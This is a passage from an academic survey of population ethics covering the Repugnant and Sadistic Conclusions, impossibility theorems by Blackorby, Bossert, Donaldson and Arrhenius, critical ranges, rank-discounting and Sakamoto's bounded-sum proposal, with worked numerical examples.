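Bossert and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. They consider principles that assign n people at the same utility u the value

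f(n)(u − γ),

where γ is a fixed reference level and f is a positive factor that never falls as n rises. If γ is zero, this is a variable-value principle of the kind Hurka proposed. If γ is positive and f(n) equals n, it gives the critical-level formula.

The definition leaves open how to rank unequal populations, so they add a *limit property*, which makes a fixed group's influence negligible as more and more people join it at some level k. For any margin, however small, once enough people have been added, the combined population must be no better than a population of the same size in which everyone is above k by that margin, and no worse than one in which everyone is below k by that margin.

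Any principle with these properties that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the addition form of the Sadistic Conclusion. The proof has two cases:

- If γ is positive, start with a large population above γ. Adding one bad life leaves it better than an equal population at γ. Adding enough people between zero and γ makes it worse than an equal population at γ.
- If γ is zero or negative, the factor must have an upper limit. Start with a population so large that the factor is nearly at that limit. One bad life then has almost no effect, whereas enough barely good lives pull the outcome down towards their own level, and the factor can no longer rise enough to compensate.

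This theorem also applies to some principles that violate same-number utilitarianism. One such principle multiplies the *median* utility by a factor with an upper limit. It ranks three people at 1, 2 and 3 above three people at 0, 0 and 6, although total utility is 6 in both cases. Maximin and geometrism lack the limit property, because a single very badly off or very well off person can have a large influence no matter how many others there are.

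When existing lives are bad, variable-value principles can also count adding a life not worth living as an improvement. With the same factors as before, two people at −100 have a value of −200, and adding a third person at −20 raises this to about −191. Hurka proposed using total utility whenever the average is zero or below, which removes this problem. The Sadistic Conclusion remains, however, because the example with 10 people at 100 involves only positive averages.

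The philosopher Alan Carter suggested another natural compromise, in which value increases with both average and total utility. Blackorby and colleagues show that this principle also counts adding some bad lives as an improvement. If two people each have a utility of −10, adding someone at 0 makes the outcome better because it raises the average and leaves the total unchanged. Adding someone at −10 makes it worse because the average stays the same and the total falls. If a critical level exists, it must therefore lie between −10 and 0, and adding anyone between that level and 0 makes the outcome better.

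### A theorem for the whole-population form

These results do not hold for the whole-population form, since average utilitarianism avoids both that form and the Repugnant Conclusion. A theorem for that form needs another premise, and Blackorby and colleagues use utility independence. Their result appears as Theorem 2 in their 2001 paper and as Theorem 10 in the discussion paper that became Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), *Population Principles with Number‐Dependent Critical Levels*.

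Their theorem assumes the Pareto principle, continuity, indifference to who has which utility, the existence of critical levels, and utility independence. Any principle that satisfies all of these and has no negative critical levels implies at least one of the Repugnant Conclusion and the whole-population form of the Sadistic Conclusion.

The first step is to show that critical levels can depend only on population size. Suppose that adding someone at 5 to a particular group of ten leaves the outcome exactly as good. The addition doesn't affect the ten, so under utility independence their utilities cannot matter to the comparison, and the critical level for any other ten people must also be 5. The theorem therefore still holds if only one outcome of each size has a critical level, because utility independence extends that level to every other outcome of the same size.

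If we add same-number utilitarianism for simplicity, the value of a population is

V = (u₁ + … + uₙ) − Sₙ, where Sₙ = c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁.

Here c₁ is the critical level when one person already exists, c₂ the level when two do, and so on. The starting value c₀ does not affect comparisons between non-empty populations.

Now suppose the principle avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Then for some n, h and l, no larger number m of people at l is better than n people at h. This means that

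ml − Sₘ ≤ nh − Sₙ.

Let K be the right-hand side, which stays fixed as m grows. Rearranging gives Sₘ ≥ ml − K, so the sum of the critical levels must grow at least in proportion to population size, apart from a fixed amount. The value of m people at l/2 is therefore at most K − ml/2. This falls without limit as m grows, so enough of these good lives are worse than any given population of bad lives, which is the whole-population form of the Sadistic Conclusion. The argument also works with transformed utilities and does not require critical levels to be non-negative.

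For example, suppose the critical level is 0 when up to three people exist and 9 when four or more exist, with c₀ = 0. Six people at 1 have a total of 6, but the fifth and sixth each incur a deduction of 9, so the population's value is 6 − 18 = −12. One person at −10 has a value of −10, which is better.

Making critical levels positive only at occasional population sizes would avoid this but bring back the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose the critical level is 30 when the existing population is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and 0 otherwise. A million people with wellbeing 1 then incur only 20 deductions of 30 and have a value of 999,400, while 10 people with wellbeing 100 have a value of 880. The 2001 paper's condition for avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, that some sequence of critical levels does not approach zero, is therefore too weak. The average critical level has to stay above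 some positive number as the population grows.

Number-dependent critical levels also make the ranking depend on how many unaffected people there are. In the parent's choice between helping a disabled child and having a second child, the family's total utility is 11 with one child and 12 with two. Having two children is better by 1 if the critical levels are the 0 and 9 above and Euclid is the only other person who ever lives, however well his life went. Blackorby and colleagues then suppose that Euclid turns out to have had a twin. The second child is now the fifth person, so 9 is deducted and having one child is better by 8. It is hard to see why discovering an ancient twin should affect this decision.

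### Restricted critical-level utilitarianism

*Restricted critical-level utilitarianism*, which Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson built to avoid both conclusions in their sense, uses a positive parameter a and three formulas:

| Average utility | Value | With a = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Above a | Total utility minus a for each person | 10 people at 100: 700 |
| Above zero, up to a | Average utility divided by a, minus 1 | 4 people at 10: about −0.67 |
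| Zero or below | Total utility minus 1 | 1 person at −30: −31 |

Values are above 0 in the top row, between −1 and 0 in the middle row, and −1 or lower in the bottom row. A population of only good lives is therefore always better than one of only bad lives, so the principle avoids the whole-population form. It also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because a population with everyone at 1 has a value of about −0.97, whatever its size.

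The three economists consider this the only satisfactory family of principles for someone who rejects negative critical levels and insists on avoiding both conclusions as the economists define them. They reject average utilitarianism, even with Hurka's repair, because it ranks any number of people at well-being level 100 below one person at a trivially higher level. Variable-value principles require us to choose the population size at which the factor levels off. Blackorby and colleagues doubt that anyone could choose that size without considering how many people the solar system or universe can support, which would confuse what is valuable with what is possible.

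However, the restricted principle satisfies same-number utilitarianism and has a critical level for every outcome, so it cannot avoid the addition form. Suppose a = 30 and one person exists at 20. Adding one person at −1 gives an average of 9.5, while adding ten people at 1 gives an average of about 2.7. Both averages fall in the middle range, where the principle matches average utilitarianism, so it ranks adding the bad life above adding the ten people at 1.

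It also violates utility independence. Return to the parent's choice, with Euclid as the only other person and a parameter of 2:

| Euclid's utility | One child: average | One child: value | Two children: average | Two children: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 15 | 5.5 | 14 |
| −14 | −1 | −4 | −0.5 | −3 |

Having one child is better if Euclid's life was good, but having two is better if it was bad enough. The 2001 draft misprints two of these figures, giving the two-child average as 6.5 and its value as 18 when Euclid is at 10. The correct figures support the draft's conclusion, but a value of 18 would contradict it by making two children the better choice.

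## Weakening the assumptions: Arrhenius's theorems, incomplete rankings and recent proposals

The general proof relies on same-number utilitarianism and on the existence of critical levels. Arrhenius's theorem of 2000 needs neither assumption.

### Arrhenius's theorem

The theorem uses three conditions:

- *Dominance*: if two populations have the same size, and everyone in A is better off than everyone in B, then A is better.
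- *Addition*: if it is bad to add some people who are all worse off than the existing ones, then it is at least as bad to add a larger number at even lower levels.
- *Minimal Non-Extreme Priority*: for some number n, adding n excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding n + 1 barely good lives.

A principle that meets these conditions must imply the Repugnant Conclusion, the addition form of the Sadistic Conclusion, or the *Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion*. The Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion is that a population with equal well-being can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower total well-being.

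To see why, suppose that a principle meets the conditions and avoids all three conclusions. Since it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of barely good ones. Let that population be 10 people at level 100, and count levels 1 to 4 as barely good. Suppose also that n = 5 in the priority condition.

| Population | Compared with the row above |
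|---|---|
| 1,486 people at 2 | |
| 10 people at 100 and 1,476 at 3 | Better, by Dominance |
| 10 people at 100 and 6 at 4 | At least as good, by the argument below |
| 15 people at 100 and one at −1 | At least as good, by Minimal Non-Extreme Priority |
| 15 people at 100 and 1,471 at 1 | At least as good, by avoidance of the Sadistic Conclusion |
| 1,486 people at 2 | At least as good, by avoidance of the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion |

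By transitivity, 1,486 people at 2 are better than 1,486 people at 2, which is impossible.

A separate argument shows that the third row is at least as good as the second. Ten people at 100 are at least as good as 1,486 people at 4, because the principle avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. The population of 1,486 is perfectly equal and has a higher total than the second row, so it is at least as good as that row. Adding 1,476 people at 3 to the original ten is therefore no improvement. If adding six people at 4 does no harm, the third row is at least as good as the second. If it does some harm, the Addition condition implies that adding 1,476 people at 3 is at least as bad, and the same result follows.

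Critical-level utilitarianism with a positive critical level meets all three conditions, but it implies the Sadistic Conclusion. If the critical level a is 30, the person at −1 in the fourth row contributes −31, while the 1,471 people at 1 who replace that person contribute −42,659. Total utilitarianism implies the Repugnant Conclusion instead. Maximin fails the priority condition, because no number of excellent lives can make up for one slightly bad life.

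### How its assumptions differ from the economists'

| Purpose | Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson | Arrhenius |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking populations of the same size | Same-number utilitarianism | Dominance, Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, avoidance of the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion |
| Connecting populations of different sizes | Critical levels, or a weaker regularity condition | Addition |
| Structure of the ranking | Complete and transitive | Complete and transitive |

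Arrhenius assumes strictly less about populations of the same size, since same-number utilitarianism implies all three of his requirements. His theorem therefore also applies to principles that give limited priority to the worst off.

But the Addition condition is not weaker than the existence of critical levels. Under the earlier principle, whose critical level is 30 when the existing population is a power of two and 0 otherwise, every outcome has a critical level. Yet if four people exist at 100, adding one person at 20 contributes −10, while adding three people at 19 contributes 27, so the larger and worse-off addition is better. Arrhenius defends the condition on the grounds that, to the best of his knowledge, every welfarist theory in the literature satisfied it.

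The condition also rules out the principle that avoided the general theorem by ranking one-person outcomes with positive utility above all larger outcomes. Under this principle, adding one person at utility 50 to one person at 100 makes the outcome worse, but adding three people at 49 instead is less bad because it gives a higher total.

### The sixth theorem and the Additive Impossibility Result

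The 2000 theorem is not a problem for someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, presents the sixth in a series of theorems. This one applies to that position too, and it does not assume completeness. It replaces avoidance of the Sadistic Conclusion with *Weak Non-Sadism*: there is some number of lives at some negative level such that adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding those negative lives. The negative lives can be as numerous and as terrible as we like.

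A positive critical level violates even this condition. With a critical level of a = 30, adding 1,000 people at welfare level −1,000 contributes −1,030,000, while adding 35,518 people at welfare level 1 contributes −1,030,022, which is worse.

The theorem also replaces avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion with the condition that, for any existing population, adding some group of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some group of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones. The other premises are a version of Dominance and two conditions on trade-offs. Under *General Non-Extreme Priority*, large enough gains to enough people can outweigh a slight loss to one person, however badly off that person is. Under *Non-Elitism*, gains to enough worse-off people can outweigh a slight loss to one better-off person.

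Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives a short proof. Start with some excellent lives and a large background of barely good ones, and change the population as follows:

1. Make some of the background lives terrible and enough of the others excellent. General Non-Extreme Priority allows this.
2. Replace the terrible lives with a vast number of barely good ones, by Weak Non-Sadism.
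3. Lower all the excellent lives to a barely good level while slightly raising the many lives below that level, by Non-Elitism.

No step makes the outcome worse, and a final small gain for everyone makes it better. Adding enough barely good lives to the background is therefore better than adding the excellent ones. Another trade like the one in step 1 puts terrible lives into the larger population as well.

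Thomas also found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof. In the proof, the background population has to depend on how many terrible lives there are and how bad they are, but Arrhenius's condition lets the terrible lives depend on the background. The theorem therefore needs a slightly stronger condition, under which one choice of terrible lives works for every background, though this change does little to weaken the theorem.

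Weak Non-Sadism is less secure for someone who already rejects mere addition. Suppose we add a thousand terrible lives to trillions of excellent ones. The result may still be better than a world in which every life is barely good. Anyone who rejects mere addition to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion thinks that adding enough barely good lives to the excellent ones could make things worse than that world. On this view, adding the terrible lives would be better than adding the barely good ones.

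A more recent theorem, the Additive Impossibility Result, avoids this problem by requiring only that some population consisting entirely of bad lives be worse than every population of good lives. This is nearly the same as avoiding the whole-population form of the Sadistic Conclusion, so theories with a positive critical level still fail this requirement. But the theorem's repugnant result concerns additions to a background population. However many excellent lives could be added, and however good they are, adding very bad lives and enough barely good ones instead is not always worse. Average utilitarianism meets the requirement about bad lives but has this repugnant implication.

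### Dropping completeness

The 2000 theorem needs completeness. Arrhenius points out that without it, avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion implies only that some excellent population is at least as good as, *or incomparable with*, every barely good one.

Parfit had suggested that adding barely good lives might make an outcome neither worse nor at least as good. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson turned this into a principle in 1996 by replacing the single critical level with an interval. Under a *critical range* from 0 to 30, one population is better than another of a different size only if it is better at every critical level in the range. Populations of the same size are still ranked by total utility.

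| Comparison | Values at a critical level of 0 | Values at a critical level of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 people at 1 and 10 people at 100 | 1,001 and 1,000 | −29,029 and 700 |
| One person at −30 and 4 people at 10 | −30 and 40 | −60 and −80 |
| 10 people at 10 and 25 people at 20 | 100 and 500 | −200 and −250 |

The order reverses in each row, so all three pairs are incomparable. This range avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because, at a critical level of 30, no number of people at 1 is better than ten people at 100. It avoids both forms of the Sadistic Conclusion because, at a critical level of 0, good lives always count as better than bad ones. It also satisfies mere addition, since adding good lives is an improvement at that level and so cannot make an outcome worse overall.

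According to *Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025), Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson had already identified in their 1997 article which intervals avoid both conclusions. The interval must start at or below zero and end above it. A further drawback of starting below zero is that adding a slightly bad life would no longer make an outcome worse.

Bossert and colleagues describe such principles differently, using a fixed critical level and a margin. For a range from 0 to 30, the critical level is 15 and the margin is 15 times the difference in population size. Ten people at 100 have a value of 850, and 1,001 people at 1 have a value of −14,014. The populations differ by 991 people, so the smaller one ranks higher only if its value is greater by at least 14,865. The actual difference is 14,864.

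They also consider constant margins, which are the same for every difference in population size. With a positive critical level, a constant margin does not prevent the Sadistic Conclusion, since the combined shortfall of enough barely good lives from that level will exceed the margin. Their condition for avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion wrongly allows a critical level of zero with a constant margin. With a margin of 10, for example, 1,010 people at 1 are better than 10 people at 100, and similar numbers exist for any other pair of levels. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion with a critical level of zero, the margin has to grow at least in proportion to the difference in population size.

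A slightly different version, the *critical band*, requires one population to be at least as good as the other at every level, rather than better. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, show that the two versions can give different rankings at the endpoints. Adding someone at exactly zero makes an outcome worse under a band from 0 to 30, but incomparable to the original under the same range with both endpoints included.

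### Whether incomparability has a justification

This solution leaves many pairs of populations unranked. It does not rank ten people at 100 above 1,001 people at 1, or four good lives above one bad one. It also does not rank the 25 people at 20 above the 10 people at 10, although everyone in the larger population is equally well off and better off than anyone in the smaller one.

Incomparability can also prevent a loss to existing people from making an outcome worse overall. If ten people are at 100, lowering one of them to 80 makes the outcome worse. But if we also add someone at 29, the result is better than the original at a critical level of 0 (1,009 against 1,000) and worse at 30 (679 against 700), so it is no longer worse overall.

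Arrhenius objects that a view on which only welfare matters has no good reason for these gaps in the ranking. The obvious reason would be that we cannot compare different people's welfare, but that would make far too many outcomes incomparable and lead to impossibility theorems like Kenneth Arrow's even when the population is fixed.

Bossert and colleagues reply that direct comparison is hard because people who exist in one population may have no counterparts in the other. This is a reason for caution, but it does not fit their principle, which ranks ten people at 100 against ten entirely different people at 99 even though neither group has counterparts in the other.

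Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, agrees with the philosopher John Broome that the interval is ad hoc. Both model incomparability on Sartre's student, who must choose between fighting in the war and caring for his mother. Each option is better in one respect, and the respects have no precise weights. Adding a good life does not seem to make an outcome worse in any respect, so Nebel sees no similar conflict there. He looks for incommensurability within well-being instead, and suggests that no number of barely good lives contains as much well-being as a population of excellent ones. This gives a reason to resist the Repugnant Conclusion, but it abandons the assumption that a single number measures how well a life goes.

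Parfit took a similar approach. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, recounts that Parfit first held that a difference in numbers makes outcomes less precisely comparable. After Arrhenius criticized this view, Parfit appealed to a conflict between the quality of the best things in life and the quantity of well-being. This conflict can also arise between populations of the same size, so unlike differences in number alone, it could undermine conditions such as Non-Elitism.

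The theory of choice under risk provides some support for the interval. In *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) combine a standard framework for incomplete preferences with a Pareto condition for risky prospects and some basic axioms, and derive a form of utilitarianism with a set of critical levels. This gives someone who already accepts incompleteness a reason to adopt this form of it, but not a reason to accept incompleteness in the first place.

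### Rank-discounting

Complete rankings can also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by giving up same-number utilitarianism. Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, order people from worst off to best off and give each successive person less weight. With a critical level of zero and no transformation of utilities, the value of a population is

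V = u₁ + βu₂ + β²u₃ + …,

where u₁ is the lowest utility and β is between zero and one. Sider's geometrism gives the greatest weight to the best off among people with good lives, whereas rank-discounting favours the worst off and never prefers an unequal distribution to an equal one with the same total.

If β is one half, the weights never add up to more than 2. Ten people at 100 then have a value of nearly 200, while any number of people at 1 have a value below 2, so the principle avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It also avoids what Asheim and Zuber call the *very sadistic conclusion*, essentially the whole-population form of the Sadistic Conclusion, because a population of only good lives always has positive value and a population of only bad lives always has negative value.

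Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's theorem for that form assumes utility independence. Rank-discounting violates this assumption because adding a person changes the rank, and therefore the weight, of everyone better off than that person.

Rank-discounting does not avoid the addition form of the Sadistic Conclusion. If the existing population is one person at 100, adding one person at −1 gives −1 + 50 = 49, while adding two people at 1 gives 1 + 0.5 + 25 = 26.5, so adding the bad life is better. Franz and Spears designed their equivalence between mere addition and avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion to include rank-dependent principles, which earlier results of this kind had left out. Because rank-discounting violates mere addition, their result implies that it cannot avoid the Sadistic Conclusion.

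Because the weights have a finite sum, tiny gains to any number of very well-off people cannot justify a large enough loss to someone who is badly off. This is attractive even when population size is fixed, but the finite sum also gives extreme priority to the worst off. Suppose one person is at 1, twenty are at 10 and a million are at 100. With β at one half, raising the worst-off person by 0.001 outweighs lowering the million people to 11, because the twenty in the middle push the million to ranks with very small weights. The same problem arises with a β closer to one, but it takes more people in the middle.

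Duplicating everyone can also change the ranking. With the same β, a population with one person at 0 and one at 10 has a value of 5, and a population with two people at 3 has a value of 4.5. If we double the number of people at each level, the values become 3.75 and 5.625, so the second population now ranks higher. Asheim and Zuber accept this and acknowledge that we must then take unaffected people into account when evaluating a policy, which brings back the problem of Euclid and the space colonists.

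### A bounded sum with a geometric mean

In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, Sakamoto (2024) proposes a complete ranking that avoids even the addition form. It satisfies the Pareto principle, continuity across population sizes, indifference to who has which utility, and the condition that transfers from richer to poorer people never make things worse. The general proof does not apply because these conditions do not include same-number utilitarianism.

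The value of a population is the sum of two parts. The first increases with total utility but has an upper limit, say 1. The second is the geometric mean of the utilities, which counts as zero if anyone's utility is zero or below. Ten people at utility 100 have a value of at least 100, while any number of people at utility 2 have a value of at most 3. Adding bad lives reduces the geometric mean to zero and lowers the total, so adding good lives is never worse than adding bad ones.

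In the general proof, the newcomer's utility falls from the critical level to −1 while the original ten people gain. Under Sakamoto's principle, no gain to the ten can compensate for this fall, because the outcome's value cannot exceed 1 once anyone is at −1. The principle fails Arrhenius's priority condition for the same reason. It ranks a trillion people at 100 together with one person at zero below a single person at 2. Sakamoto considers such fragility implausible and says the principle avoids the two conclusions only superficially.

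He also shows what happens if we try to remove it. Suppose that large enough gains to existing people can make up for adding one person at zero, so that ten people at 1,000 and one at zero are at least as good as ten people at 100. Continuity and avoidance of the Sadistic Conclusion imply that, after the first person at zero, adding more people at zero makes no difference, so we can replace the one with 4,991. Sharing the total of 10,000 equally among all 5,001 people gives each slightly less than 2, so 5,001 people at 2 are better than ten people at 100.

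Sakamoto notes that this proof works without completeness. But the proof does not rule out the range from 0 to 30. He counts a principle as avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion only if it ranks adding good lives at least as high as adding bad ones, and the range does not rank some of these additions against each other.
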